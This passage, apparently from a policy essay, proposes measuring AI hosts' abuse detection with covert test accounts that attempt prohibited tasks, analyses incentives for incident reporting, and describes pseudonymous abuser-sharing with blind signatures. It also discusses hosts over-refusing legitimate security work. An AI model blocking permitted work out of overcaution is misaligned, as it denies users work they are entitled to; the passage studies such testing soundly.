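A better measure would be how many planted abusers a host catches. An independent tester could open accounts with the host's general consent, but without saying when or under what names, and use them to attempt a fixed set of prohibited tasks. The tester would keep the output private and then destroy it. If a host stopped 160 of 200 attempts, its detection rate would be 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The test would expose no real customer's prompts, and a host wouldn't lower its score by looking harder for abuse. The tester could also measure how quickly each host acted on a complaint. But a host that blocked everything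 suspicious would score well, so the tester should also run legitimate security work through other accounts and publish how often the host refused it.

Some incidents will still come to light only if the host reports them. A host will report an incident only if the business it would lose by reporting is less than what it would lose if caught hiding the incident, multiplied by the chance of being caught. If reporting would cost the host $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, being caught would have to cost it more than $500,000. Reducing the cost of reporting is easier than raising the cost of being caught. To reduce it, hosts could report to a body that published combined figures after a delay and named only hosts that had concealed an incident or failed to act on one. Customers whose data was involved would still need to know immediately.

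Hosts also need to warn one another about abusers without circulating names. A scheme that Friedman and Resnick designed for online communities could help. A trusted body checks each customer's identity and certifies a single permanent pseudonym. It uses a blind signature, which is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows that the customer has a pseudonym but not which one. A host that suspended a customer for extortion could then share the pseudonym and the reason, and other hosts could refuse that customer without learning who it was.

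Criminals could still use stolen identity documents or borrow an honest customer's account, and hosts that shared records could follow one pseudonym across the market. Sharing records would also spread mistakes. CISA tells network operators to record why they block an address, review their lists regularly and answer questions from anyone they may have blocked by mistake. A shared list of AI customers would need the same rules and an expiry date for each entry, particularly because security researchers would probably be listed more often than most customers.
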